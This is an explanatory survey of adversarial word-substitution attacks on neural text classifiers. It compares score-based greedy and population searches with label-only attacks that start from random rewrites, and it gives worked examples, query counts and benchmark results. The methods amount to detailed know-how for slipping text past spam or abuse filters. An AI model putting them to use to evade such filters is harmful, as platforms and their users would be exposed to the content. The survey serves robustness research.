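# Score-based and decision-based attacks on text classifiers, and how sharp output distributions change which one works

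## What can an attacker on a text classifier see and change?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters, detectors of abusive comments, and tools that sort product reviews into positive and negative. Many are neural networks. An adversarial attack rewrites a text slightly so that the classifier under attack, called the victim classifier, puts it in the wrong class while a human reader still understands it the same way. A spammer could use such an attack to get spam past a filter, and a seller could use one to make bad reviews count as good. Researchers run the same attacks to find out how easily a classifier can be fooled.

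In practice, attackers rarely have a copy of the classifier they are attacking, so they send it texts and read the output. Some services return a probability for every class, while others return only the name of the predicted class. This difference is central to much of the research on attacking text classifiers.

### From a text to a label

*Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design of a neural text classifier. The first layer turns each word into a vector of numbers, because the network cannot compute with words directly. Several hidden layers transform those vectors, and a final "softmax" layer maps the result to a probability for each class. The numbers that enter the softmax, one per class, are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label.

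Take a classifier that sorts film reviews into two classes, positive and negative, and give it the sentence "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly", whose correct label is positive. Suppose the network computes a logit of 2 for positive and −1 for negative (these values are only for illustration). The softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities by

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

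where $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that is 1 unless somebody sets it otherwise. These probabilities are the classifier's scores, and the score of the predicted class is its confidence. With two classes only the gap between the logits matters, here 3, and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-3/T})$.

The entropy of the scores, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, measures how spread out they are. For two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. The same two logits give very different scores at different temperatures.

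| Temperature | Score for positive | Score for negative | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (flat) | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.840 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.275 |
| 0.25 (sharp) | 0.999994 | 0.000006 | 0.0001 |

The label is "positive" in every row. Dividing all logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest, so, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out, temperature has no effect on accuracy. They also give the two limits. As $T$ grows without bound every class approaches a probability of $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches 0 the whole probability collapses onto one class. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the path between the limits has no detours. Writing $\beta$ for $1/T$, and measuring entropy with natural logarithms, they obtain

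$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where the variance is that of the logit of a class drawn at random from the scores. A variance is never negative, so lowering the temperature can never raise the entropy. They show too that nobody needs the logits to change the temperature: raising each probability to the power $\beta$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same answer.

An output distribution can be sharp even without a low temperature. A network that computed logits of 8 and −4 for the sentence would produce the bottom row of the table at $T = 1$, because the probabilities depend only on the ratio of the logit gap to the temperature. A label given with high confidence can still be wrong, and Guo and colleagues found that modern networks' confidence tends to exceed their accuracy.

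### What the attacker may change

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library of attacks on language models, gives an example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the rating to negative with 100% confidence.

The rewritten sentence is an adversarial example. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state the general condition. For a classifier $F$, an original text $X$ and a rewritten text $X_{\text{adv}}$,

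$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

where Sim is some measure of similarity and $\epsilon$ the least similarity allowed. Without the second condition the task would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a good review with a bad one and call the changed label a success.

Similarity is harder to define for text than for images. An attacker on an image classifier can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, but there is no slightly different version of the word "superb". Attackers have tried misspelling words, inserting phrases and paraphrasing whole sentences. Jin and colleagues object that misspellings and inserted phrases tend to read unnaturally, and Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) add in *Learning to Attack* that rewriting whole sentences may change the correct label as well as the predicted one. Word substitution,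 which replaces single words with near-synonyms, has become the dominant method. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the fact that a well-chosen substitution usually keeps the sentence grammatical.

Jin and colleagues apply the usual constraints on word substitution in sequence. For each word to be replaced, they take the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, and keep those whose cosine similarity to the original (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) is above 0.7. They drop candidates with a different part of speech, so that a verb replaces a verb. Then they put each remaining candidate into the sentence, encode the old and new sentences as vectors with a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and reject the candidate if the two vectors are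 too far apart.

Papers set these limits differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets common limits for testing defences: at most 50 synonyms per word, a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, and a cap on the share of words changed. The cap is 30% for AG News, whose news items average 44 words, and 10% for IMDB, whose film reviews average 208. The paper also limits the attacker to 50 queries per word of the text.

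The sentence in the running example has nine words. Attacks normally leave function words alone, which rules out "the" (twice), "is" and "and", and leaves "acting", "superb", "story", "moves" and "quickly". If each of these had 50 acceptable substitutes, there would be $51^5$, or about 345 million, versions of the sentence, including the original. A 30% cap allows at most two changed words, which cuts the number of rewrites to $5 \times 50 + 10 \times 50^2 = 25{,}250$. With a limit of 450 queries, the attacker can try fewer than 2% of these and has to use the classifier's replies to choose which ones.

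These automatic checks are fairly loose substitutes for human judgement. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on AG News, their method changed 22% of the words on average, and the mean similarity between the original and altered texts was only 0.57. Liu and colleagues tracked a greedy attack on four IMDB reviews and found that it replaced more words and similarity fell as the search pushed the classifier towards the wrong class. Some of the texts counted as successes in this literature would seem odd to a careful reader.

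### What the attacker may see

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers on machine-learning systems by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers have full knowledge, black-box attackers have little or none, and gray-box attackers fall in between. For text classifiers, a finer division based on what the attacker receives from the victim model is more useful.

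An attacker with the most access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change in each word's vector would change the error. The attacker can also run as many trials as the hardware allows. NIST includes knowledge of any defence in this case. Outsiders rarely have this access to a commercial service, but a developer testing their own classifier always does.

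The next attacker can only send queries, and receives scores in reply. For the example sentence at temperature 1, the scores would be 0.953 for positive and 0.047 for negative. An attack that uses these numbers is called score-based, or soft-label. If the service returns only the word "positive", the attacker needs a decision-based, or hard-label, attack. Both are black-box attacks with query access, and NIST's definition of that access covers both kinds of reply. A label from a two-class classifier carries at most one bit of information, and usually less here, since most rewrites leave the label unchanged. Scores tell the attacker more per query because changing a single word can shift a score in its third decimal place even when the label stays the same.

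In the most restricted case, the attacker gets no replies from the victim and has only data similar to its training data. The attacker can train a substitute classifier on that data, attack the substitute, and hope that the resulting texts also fool the victim. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) call these transfer-based attacks in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their paper, which was on image classifiers, divided attacks into gradient-, score-, transfer- and decision-based types. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) later applied this division to text in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*. Zang and colleagues use a slightly different list that ends with "blind" attacks, which make changes such as random misspellings or paraphrases with no information about the victim.

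An attacker can always use a method that needs less access than they have. For example, a decision-based attack also works on a classifier that reports probabilities, because the attacker can ignore everything except which score is largest. But a score-based attack doesn't work on a classifier that returns only labels.

Researchers disagree about which kind of access is realistic. Brendel and colleagues wrote that real applications rarely expose scores, and Maheshwary and colleagues call the assumption that they do unrealistic. Zang and colleagues consider both score access and label-only access plausible, because they attacked one commercial sentiment service, Microsoft's Azure Text Analytics, through its scores and another, MeaningCloud, through its labels alone. The access an attacker gets therefore depends on the service, and a provider can change what it returns.

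### How researchers measure an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the attack. It is also called accuracy under attack, after-attack accuracy or adversarial accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the attack changes. The perturbation rate is the number of replaced words divided by the length of the text. The query count is the average number of times the attacker calls the classifier per text, and the query budget is the most calls the attacker may make. Recent papers on decision-based attacks, such as *PivotAttack* (2026) and *LBA* (2026), include a query budget in the definition of the attacker's task.

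In Li and colleagues' results for an undefended BERT on AG News, a score-based attack reduced accuracy from 94.5% (clean accuracy) to 19.1% (robust accuracy), with a success rate of 79.6% and an average of 317 queries per text. The success rate is close to $(94.5 - 19.1)/94.5$ because there is no point in attacking a text that the classifier already gets wrong. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts success only over correctly classified texts. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) instead defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the success rate, which for the same BERT would give 20.4% rather than 19.1%. This gap grows as clean accuracy falls.

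A bigger difficulty is that robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier. Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on the same sentiment classifier, a small recurrent network with a clean accuracy of 77.3%. Its robust accuracy ranged from 2.23% under an attack that used only scores to 64.57% under one that had access to gradients, and was 23.46%, 25.51% and 59.01% under the other three. The attacks also differed in how they searched and what changes they allowed, and the gradient-based one limited the number of words it could alter, so these results don't show that scores are more useful to an attacker than gradients.

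For fixed constraints, let $S(x)$ be the set of permitted versions of a text $x$, including $x$ itself. The true robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which the classifier labels every member of $S(x)$ correctly. An attack tries some members of $S(x)$, looking for one that the classifier mislabels. Finding one proves that the text is vulnerable, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains for images. A stronger attack tightens the bound, while a smaller query budget loosens it because the attack has to stop sooner.

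A defence can therefore raise measured robust accuracy in two ways. It can make the classifier label more of $S(x)$ correctly, or it can disrupt the attack's search without removing the adversarial examples. The second gives only an illusion of robustness, but the measured figure doesn't distinguish between them. Brendel and colleagues complained in 2017 that weak attacks had led to premature claims of robustness. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the standard benchmark for image classifiers, where a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

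A tester with access to the model could settle the question for the nine-word review by classifying all 25,250 rewrites. But if an attacker can change up to 20 of the 100 replaceable words in a longer, 208-word film review, and each word has 50 substitutes, there are about $5 \times 10^{54}$ ways to change exactly 20. That is too many to check, so *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends that researchers report the search procedure along with any failed attack.

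## How does an attack use confidence scores to find the weak words?

Confidence scores help an attacker choose which of a text's many possible rewrites to try. If the classifier becomes much less confident when a word is removed, its answer depended on that word, so the word is a good one to replace first. Researchers call an estimate of this dependence the word's importance.

Most score-based attacks on text rank the words by importance, then replace them one at a time in that order until the label changes. This search is greedy, meaning that it makes the change that looks best at each step and never undoes it.

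### The two-step greedy search

The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019. For a text $X$ with correct label $Y$, it deletes each word $w_i$ in turn, sends the shortened text $X_{\setminus w_i}$ to the classifier $F$, and reads the score $F_Y$ for class $Y$. The importance of the word is

$$I_{w_i} = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}) & \text{if the label stays } Y \\ \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big) & \text{if the label becomes } \bar Y \end{cases}$$

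The top line measures how much the correct class's score falls when the word is deleted. If deleting the word is enough to change the label, the bottom line adds how much the new class's score rises.

With two classes, this extra term never affects the order, because a deletion that changes the label must push the original label's score below one half and so already ranks above every deletion that doesn't. With more classes, it can change the order. Suppose a news classifier gives "sport" 0.60 and "business" 0.20. Deleting one word lowers "sport" to 0.40 and raises "business" to 0.45, which changes the label. Deleting another lowers "sport" to 0.35 but leaves it in the lead. The second word ranks higher on the fall in "sport" alone, by 0.25 to 0.20. The extra term adds the 0.25 rise in "business" to the first word's importance, which brings it to 0.45 and ranks that word first.

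This example reuses the review "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly" with a slightly more confident classifier, whose positive logit exceeds its negative logit by 4.0. The temperature is 1, and the logit gaps are again illustrative.

| Text sent to the classifier | Logit gap | Score for positive | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 4.0 | 0.982 | |
| Without "superb" | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
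| Without "quickly" | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.011 |

If the other words matter even less, TextFooler attacks "superb" first and "quickly" second. It removes function words such as "the" from the ranking, finds substitutes for "superb" that pass its similarity and grammar checks, and queries the classifier with each one. Suppose "excellent" gives a gap of 3.8 (a score of 0.978) and "grand" a gap of 1.5 (a score of 0.818). Neither changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "grand", which lowers the score more, and moves on to "quickly". Replacing it with "swiftly" gives a score of 0.769, but "hastily" takes the gap to −0.3 and the score to 0.426, which changes the label to negative. The attack ends with "The acting is grand and the story moves hastily". When several substitutes for the same word change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original.

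The cost is easy to count. The attack needs one query for the original text, one per word for the ranking, and one for each substitute it tries. For a text of $n$ words with $k$ substitutes each, the number of queries $Q$ satisfies

$$Q \leq 1 + n + nk$$

The nine-word review has five replaceable words with 50 substitutes each, so the attack needs at most $1 + 9 + 250 = 260$ queries. Here it succeeds on the second word it tries, which lowers the maximum to 110. An exhaustive search limited to two changed words would have to classify 25,250 rewrites.

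Ranking the words first keeps the number of queries proportional to the length of the text. Without a ranking, a greedy search would test every substitute for every remaining word before each change, which for this review could take $50 \times (5+4+3+2+1) = 750$ queries. In general, with $n$ words and $k$ substitutes per word, the number of queries grows as $nk$ with a ranking and as $n^2k$ without one (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*).

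### Other rankings and other substitutes

Deleting a word shows how much the classifier relies on it, but the attacker usually can't leave the word out of the final text and has to find a substitute that also lowers the score. Some important words have no such substitute. For example, WordNet, a widely used dictionary of synonyms, has none for "pie".

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) therefore included the effect of the best substitute in the ranking. Their attack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, is known as PWWS. It first computes each word's saliency $S_i$, the fall in the correct class's score when an "unknown word" token takes the word's place. It then tries all the word's synonyms and records the largest fall any of them causes, $\Delta P_i^*$. The ranking uses the product

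$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_j}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

in which a softmax turns the saliencies into weights. These weights turn out to be rather even. Two saliencies from the same text can differ by at most 1, so one word's weight can be at most $e \approx 2.7$ times another's. If the saliencies of "superb" and "quickly" were 0.101 and 0.011, the weights would differ by only 9%. The best substitute's effect therefore does most of the ranking.

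Getting this information takes more queries, because PWWS has to test every substitute for every word before it makes its first change. For the nine-word review, that would be about 260 queries, which is TextFooler's worst case. PWWS also swaps names of people and places for names of the same type that never appear in texts of the correct class. The version in TextAttack leaves this out because it requires the full dataset and its correct labels, so results reported for "PWWS" don't always come from the same attack.

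Two attacks from 2020 get their substitutes from BERT, which was pre-trained to predict missing words from their context. A fixed list of synonyms ignores context, so it may include "broke" for "poor" in a complaint about poor restaurant service, as Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE*. Their attack ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, then masks the chosen word and uses BERT to fill the gap. BERT's predictions may well include "bad" for "good", since both fit the sentence, so BAE rejects candidates that change the sentence's meaning too much. BAE can also insert a new word beside an important one.

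BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), leaves the chosen word visible while BERT makes its predictions, so the suggestions stay closer to the original meaning. It therefore needs to run BERT only once per text. For sentiment classifiers, it removes antonyms with a dictionary. It also measures importance differently, by how far the correct class's logit falls when a mask replaces the word. If all the change in the example came from the positive logit, "superb" would score 2.0 and "quickly" 0.5, a ratio of four to one, compared with about nine to one using probabilities. A service that reports only probabilities doesn't provide these logits directly.

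An older attack, DeepWordBug, uses misspellings. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. A classifier with a fixed dictionary treats every word outside it as the same unknown token, so changing "Artist" to "Artsit" hides the word from the classifier while people can still read it. DeepWordBug offers four ways to rank words:

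- The replace-one score is the fall when the unknown token takes the word's place.
- The temporal head score compares the text up to and including the word with the text that stops just before it. For "superb", it is the score of "The acting is superb" minus the score of "The acting is".
- The temporal tail score makes the same comparison for the text from the word onwards.
- The combined score is a weighted sum of the head and tail scores.

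DeepWordBug misspells the words in order of rank until it reaches a limit on the number of edits. It never tests the misspellings on the classifier, so its query count grows with $n$ alone.

### Scores as a measure of fitness

A greedy search can make a poor choice early and cannot undo it. Population-based attacks keep many rewritten versions of the text at once and choose which to develop based on the classifier's score for the attacker's target class. This score serves as the fitness in a simulation of evolution. For the full review, the fitness would be 0.018, the score for negative. Replacing "superb" with "grand" would raise it to 0.182.

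*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a genetic attack that starts with 60 versions of the text, each with one word replaced. To replace a word, the attack picks one at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms. A separate language model narrows the candidates to the four that best fit the context, and the attack keeps the one that raises the fitness most. To breed each new generation, the attack chooses parents at random, favouring fitter versions. Each word in a child comes at random from one of its two parents, and the attack then replaces one more word. The fittest version passes unchanged into the next generation. The search ends when a version gets the wanted label, or after 20 generations. At these settings, choosing substitutes alone can take about 5,000 queries per text.

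Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) replaced breeding with particle swarm optimisation in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. Each particle is one version of the text. The attack uses the wanted class's score to track the best version each particle has reached and the best version overall. In every round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the overall best. Each word has a number, called its velocity, that sets the chance of copying it. Early rounds favour a particle's own best, which keeps the versions varied, and later rounds favour the overall best. Random replacements add new words and become rarer as a version moves away from the original.

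Part of this attack's success comes from its substitutes. The attack uses HowNet, a dictionary that labels words with basic units of meaning, and treats words with the same labels as interchangeable. HowNet gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word, while the other two methods Zang and colleagues tried gave three or four. When both searches used the HowNet substitutes, the swarm succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews against BERT and a greedy search succeeded on 80.5%.

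### What the original experiments found

These attacks date from 2018 to 2020 and were tested on BERT and smaller networks without special defences, where they worked very well. Alzantot and colleagues tested the genetic attack against a recurrent network, and it succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews they tried. PWWS cut another recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB from 84.9% to 2.0%. On the same dataset, the strongest form of BAE, which both replaces and inserts words, lowered BERT's accuracy from 85% to 16%. TextFooler lowered it to 32% in the same experiment.

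Li and colleagues compared three attacks on BERT in the BERT-Attack paper. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy after the attack, then the average number of queries per text.

| Dataset (average words) | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (43) | 94.2% | 12.5%, 357 | 10.6%, 213 | 51%, 3,495 |
| Yelp reviews (157) | 95.6% | 6.6%, 743 | 5.1%, 273 | 31.0%, 6,137 |
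| IMDB reviews (215) | 90.9% | 13.6%, 1,134 | 11.4%, 454 | 45.7%, 6,493 |
| Fake news (885) | 97.8% | 19.3%, 4,403 | 15.5%, 1,558 | 58.3%, 28,508 |

BERT-Attack has better figures than TextFooler on both measures, but the table can't show which has the better search because they choose from different substitutes and apply different checks. The genetic attack's figures for IMDB and fake news come from only 50 texts each.

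Yoo and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving every search method the same substitutes and constraints. The results below are for BERT on Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Search method | WordNet substitutes | HowNet substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9%, 118 | 72.3%, 279 |
| Ranking by deletion (as in TextFooler) | 54.3%, 238 | 91.9%, 364 |
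| PWWS ranking | 58.2%, 395 | 95.1%, 1,300 |
| Greedy without a ranking | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Genetic | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

The swarm found the most adversarial examples, but it needed a very large number of queries. With WordNet substitutes, its success rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than the deletion ranking's, so at least a fifth of the reviews had an adversarial example that the deletion ranking missed. A greedy attack can therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is, even when the classifier has no defence. Yoo and colleagues recommend greedy search with a ranking when texts are long or time is limited. Otherwise they prefer the swarm or beam search, which works like greedy search but carries several of the best versions forward at each step.

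The first two rows are more surprising because, with WordNet substitutes, replacing words in random order did almost as well as ranking them and took half the queries. Jin and colleagues had found that ranking mattered much more for TextFooler. When they replaced its ranking with a random choice of words, BERT's accuracy on AG News after the attack rose from 12.5% to 80.8%. Ranking also worked better in DeepWordBug's experiments. With the same limit of 30 edits, its best ranking cut a recurrent network's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, compared with 7% for random choice.

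The experiments differ in how many words the attack could change. Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, and DeepWordBug had an edit limit, so a random attack that picked unimportant words had fewer changes left for the important ones. In the benchmark, the search could continue until it had tried every word. Ranking therefore helps most when the attacker can change only a few words, although the HowNet column shows that it can help a lot even without a cap. The benchmark's random search still used scores, because it chose each substitute by its effect on the correct class's probability.

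### Recent attempts to save queries

Many services charge for queries or watch for suspicious numbers of them, so researchers have recently tried to reduce how many an attack needs. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) describes BinarySelect, which tests groups of words. It removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the score more, and repeats this until one word is left. In a 215-word review, this finds a word in about 16 queries, while ranking every word takes 215. However, BinarySelect may overlook an important word in the half it discards, and it has to search again if the first replacement isn't enough, whereas a full ranking already has all the words in order.

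Belde and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their most efficient version finds the sentence whose removal hurts the classifier most, then tests that sentence's words one by one. If the sentence is longer than a tenth of the text, it first divides the sentence further. On IMDB reviews, against a small version of BERT, this took 362 queries per successful attack, compared with 425 for a full ranking and 484 for BinarySelect. The paper highlights the saving of about 25% over BinarySelect, but the saving over the full ranking is 15%. Against Llama 3, a much larger language model, the sentence-based versions took between 436 and 459 queries, more than the 430 for the full ranking. Replacing words still takes many of the queries, which limits how much a more efficient ranking can reduce the total.

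Another approach is to learn in advance which words to attack. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) describes a 2024 attack called ABP that ranks words from prior knowledge, and one version needs no queries to the victim. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) also prepare the substitutions in advance. They run a modified TextFooler on many IMDB reviews and record which substitutions change the label. They rate each substitution by how far it lowers the classifier's confidence, how often it has worked, how much it contributes in a simple model fitted to the classifier's outputs, and how well it preserves the meaning. To attack a new review, they apply the highest-rated substitutions that fit it until the label changes, then undo any that weren't needed.

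This attack succeeded on 99.7% of reviews with an average of 27.5 queries. That average excludes the queries used to build the dictionary, which an attacker has to make before the first attack. Building the dictionary on a similar classifier avoids most of those queries to the target, and in that test the attack still succeeded on 99.3% of reviews with 30 queries each. As the paper describes them, the steps during the attack itself need only labels. The paper's comparison with older attacks is harder to interpret because it reports 107 queries per IMDB review for TextFooler, while the original TextFooler paper reported 1,134, so the setups must differ considerably.

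A 2026 paper on transfer-based attacks, *SEP-Attack* (2026), still considers the number of queries the main practical weakness of attacks that query the victim.

### What the greedy search assumes

The greedy search depends on small edits changing the score in ways the attacker can see and learn from. Gao and colleagues present their replace-one score as a substitute for the gradient, which an attacker can't compute without the model's weights. A gradient is useful only where the output responds to small changes.

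The changes must be large enough to show up in the reported scores. If a service rounded its scores to one decimal place, the full review would get 1.0, the review without "superb" 0.9, and the review without "quickly" 1.0. The attacker would still find "superb" but could no longer tell that "quickly" mattered.

The score changes must also predict what happens later in the search. TextFooler ranks the words once, on the original text, so it assumes that "quickly" will still be worth attacking after "grand" has replaced "superb". It also assumes that if deleting a word lowers the score, some substitute for that word will lower it too, and that a few small drops will together change the label. The swarm's extra successes show that these assumptions sometimes fail even when the scores are informative.

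If the scores don't change at all, TextFooler gives every word the same importance, so the order in which it tries them is arbitrary. It keeps a substitute only if the substitute changes the label or lowers the correct class's score. Otherwise, it leaves the word as it was and moves to the next one. The search therefore never builds up a combination of changes, and it can succeed only if a single substitution changes the label.

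## How does an attack work with labels alone, and what does it cost?

Labels alone give a greedy search almost no information about which words to change. In the earlier review, "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly", deleting "superb" lowers the score for positive much more than deleting "quickly" does. The label stays "positive" both times, so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell which word matters more.

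Most decision-based attacks therefore start by changing many words at random until the classifier gets the text wrong, then undo as many of the changes as they can while keeping the label wrong. The random start often takes few queries, and most of the effort goes into making the text resemble the original again.

### How much a label can tell

The average information in a label is the entropy of the attacker's prediction of it. In a two-class task, a label therefore carries a full bit only when both classes are equally likely. If one rewrite in a hundred changes the label, each label carries about 0.08 bits on average, because the attacker could nearly always have guessed it. With $K$ classes the maximum is $\log_2 K$, or 2 bits for the four classes of AG News. A score with four decimal places can take 10,001 values, so it could carry up to 13.3 bits, but an attacker who can roughly predict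 the score learns less.

Ranking the five content words of the review means choosing among 120 possible orders, which takes 6.9 bits of information. Seven labels could in principle supply that, but only if each query had about an even chance of changing the label. Small edits to the original review are far less likely than that to change it. The attacker learns most from queries near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other.

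### Starting from a misclassified text

The random start moves the text across that boundary. In the table below, the attacker replaces three words of the review and then tries restoring each of them. The attacker sees only the labels, not the logit gaps, which are illustrative.

| Text sent to the classifier | Label | Hidden logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| "hastily" replaces "quickly" | positive | 2.2 |
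| "shifts" also replaces "moves" | positive | 2.1 |
| "grand" also replaces "superb" | negative | −0.4 |
| All three changes, but with "moves" restored | negative | −0.3 |
| All three changes, but with "quickly" restored | positive | 1.4 |
| All three changes, but with "superb" restored | positive | 2.1 |

The last three labels show that the attack requires the changes to "superb" and "quickly" but not the change to "moves". It ends with "The acting is grand and the story moves hastily", the same text that TextFooler found using scores. The attacker was lucky, since a random choice among 50 substitutes would rarely pick both "grand" and "hastily" so soon.

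*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains why it helps to work from an adversarial example instead of the original text. Changing one word in the original rarely changes the label, but changing one word in an adversarial example often restores the correct label, so the attacker learns more from each single-word change.

After the random start, the attack has a different goal from a greedy score-based search. It looks for the rewrite $x'$ that solves

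$$\max_{x'} \; \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x') \neq F(x)$$

where $x$ is the original text and $F$ the victim classifier. The attacker can compute the similarity without a query, usually with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The victim only has to answer whether a given rewrite still gets the wrong label.

### A genetic search for closer rewrites

Maheshwary and colleagues built the first widely used label-only attack on text classifiers, which later papers call HLBB, HLGA or HLA. It picks 30% of the word positions at random and replaces the words there one at a time with random synonyms, stopping as soon as the label changes. Like TextFooler, it considers up to 50 synonyms for each word, all with the same part of speech as the original.

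The attack then tests each replaced word by restoring it alone. It sorts the restorations that leave the label wrong by how similar they make the text to the original, and applies them in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label. After that, a genetic search improves what is left:

1. The attack creates a population of up to 30 texts by mutating the adversarial example at each changed position. A mutation tries the original word first. If that brings back the correct label, the mutation tries every synonym and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong.
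2. It breeds children much as the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues does, but the fitness is similarity to the original text instead of the target class's probability.
3. It filters the children by label and similarity, then mutates the remaining ones at random changed positions to form the next generation.

Restoring original words improves the attack more than the genetic search does. In attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words and gave a similarity of 0.60. Restoring words cut the changes to 6.0% and raised the similarity to 0.80. Adding the genetic search cut the changes to 3.1% and raised the similarity to 0.89.

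The genetic search also uses most of the queries. It runs for at most 100 generations and mutates each position up to 25 times. A mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and one for each of 50 synonyms, so one changed position can use up to 1,275 queries. The later attacks mainly try to do this refinement with fewer queries.

### Following a direction among word vectors

Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, replace the population with a single text and search among word vectors. Each original word $w_i$ has a vector $e_i$, and its substitute has the vector $e_i + p_i$. The displacements $p_i$ form a matrix $P$, in which a row of zeros means that the original word is back in place. The attack tries to minimise

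$$L(P) = -\lambda_1\,\mathrm{sim}(x, x') + \lambda_2 \sum_i \lVert p_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_3 \sum_i |\gamma_i|$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the magnitude in $p_i = \gamma_i \rho_i$ and $\rho_i$ is the direction. The first term rewards similarity between the whole texts, the second keeps each substitute close to the word it replaces, and the third favours changing fewer words. The weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.1.

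TextHoaxer uses the same random start as the genetic attack. At each step it then does the following:

1. It draws a random nudge $u_i$ for every word and adds $\beta u_i$ to $p_i$, with $\beta = 0.5$.
2. It turns the nudged vectors into a real text. Starting from the original, it replaces words in order of the size of their nudged displacement, each time choosing the synonym nearest to the nudged vector, and stops as soon as the label is wrong. Call this text $v'$.
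3. It compares $v'$ with the current adversarial text $x'$ and estimates a gradient for each word:

$$g_i = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(x, v') - \mathrm{sim}(x, x')}{\beta}\, u_i$$

4. It moves each $p_i$ against this gradient and shrinks it slightly towards zero, then adjusts the magnitudes $\gamma_i$ separately.

The attack moves in the direction of the nudge if the nudge produced a text closer to the original, and in the opposite direction if the text was further away. The gradient therefore describes similarity, which the attacker can measure without querying the victim. The attack uses the victim's labels only to build a valid $v'$.

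With 1,000 queries per text against BERT on MR, a dataset of one-sentence film reviews, TextHoaxer's rewrites had an average similarity of 67.3% to the originals and changed 11.9% of the words. The figures for the genetic attack were 62.5% and 14.5%. Ye and colleagues also ran TextFooler from the same random start but gave it only labels, and its figures were 56.7% and 16.3%. Without scores, TextFooler has little information for ranking words.

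Several attacks refine the same idea. LeapAttack, by Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), also estimates gradients, but first moves the text close to the decision boundary. HQA-Attack, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), recomputes the similarities after restoring each original word, because each restoration changes how much the next one would help. The attack depends on the words it cannot restore, so restoration also serves as an importance ranking. For each of those words, HQA-Attack tests a few random synonyms, picks a good one as a starting point, and uses similarity to estimate which direction leads to a better one. This avoids querying the whole synonym list.

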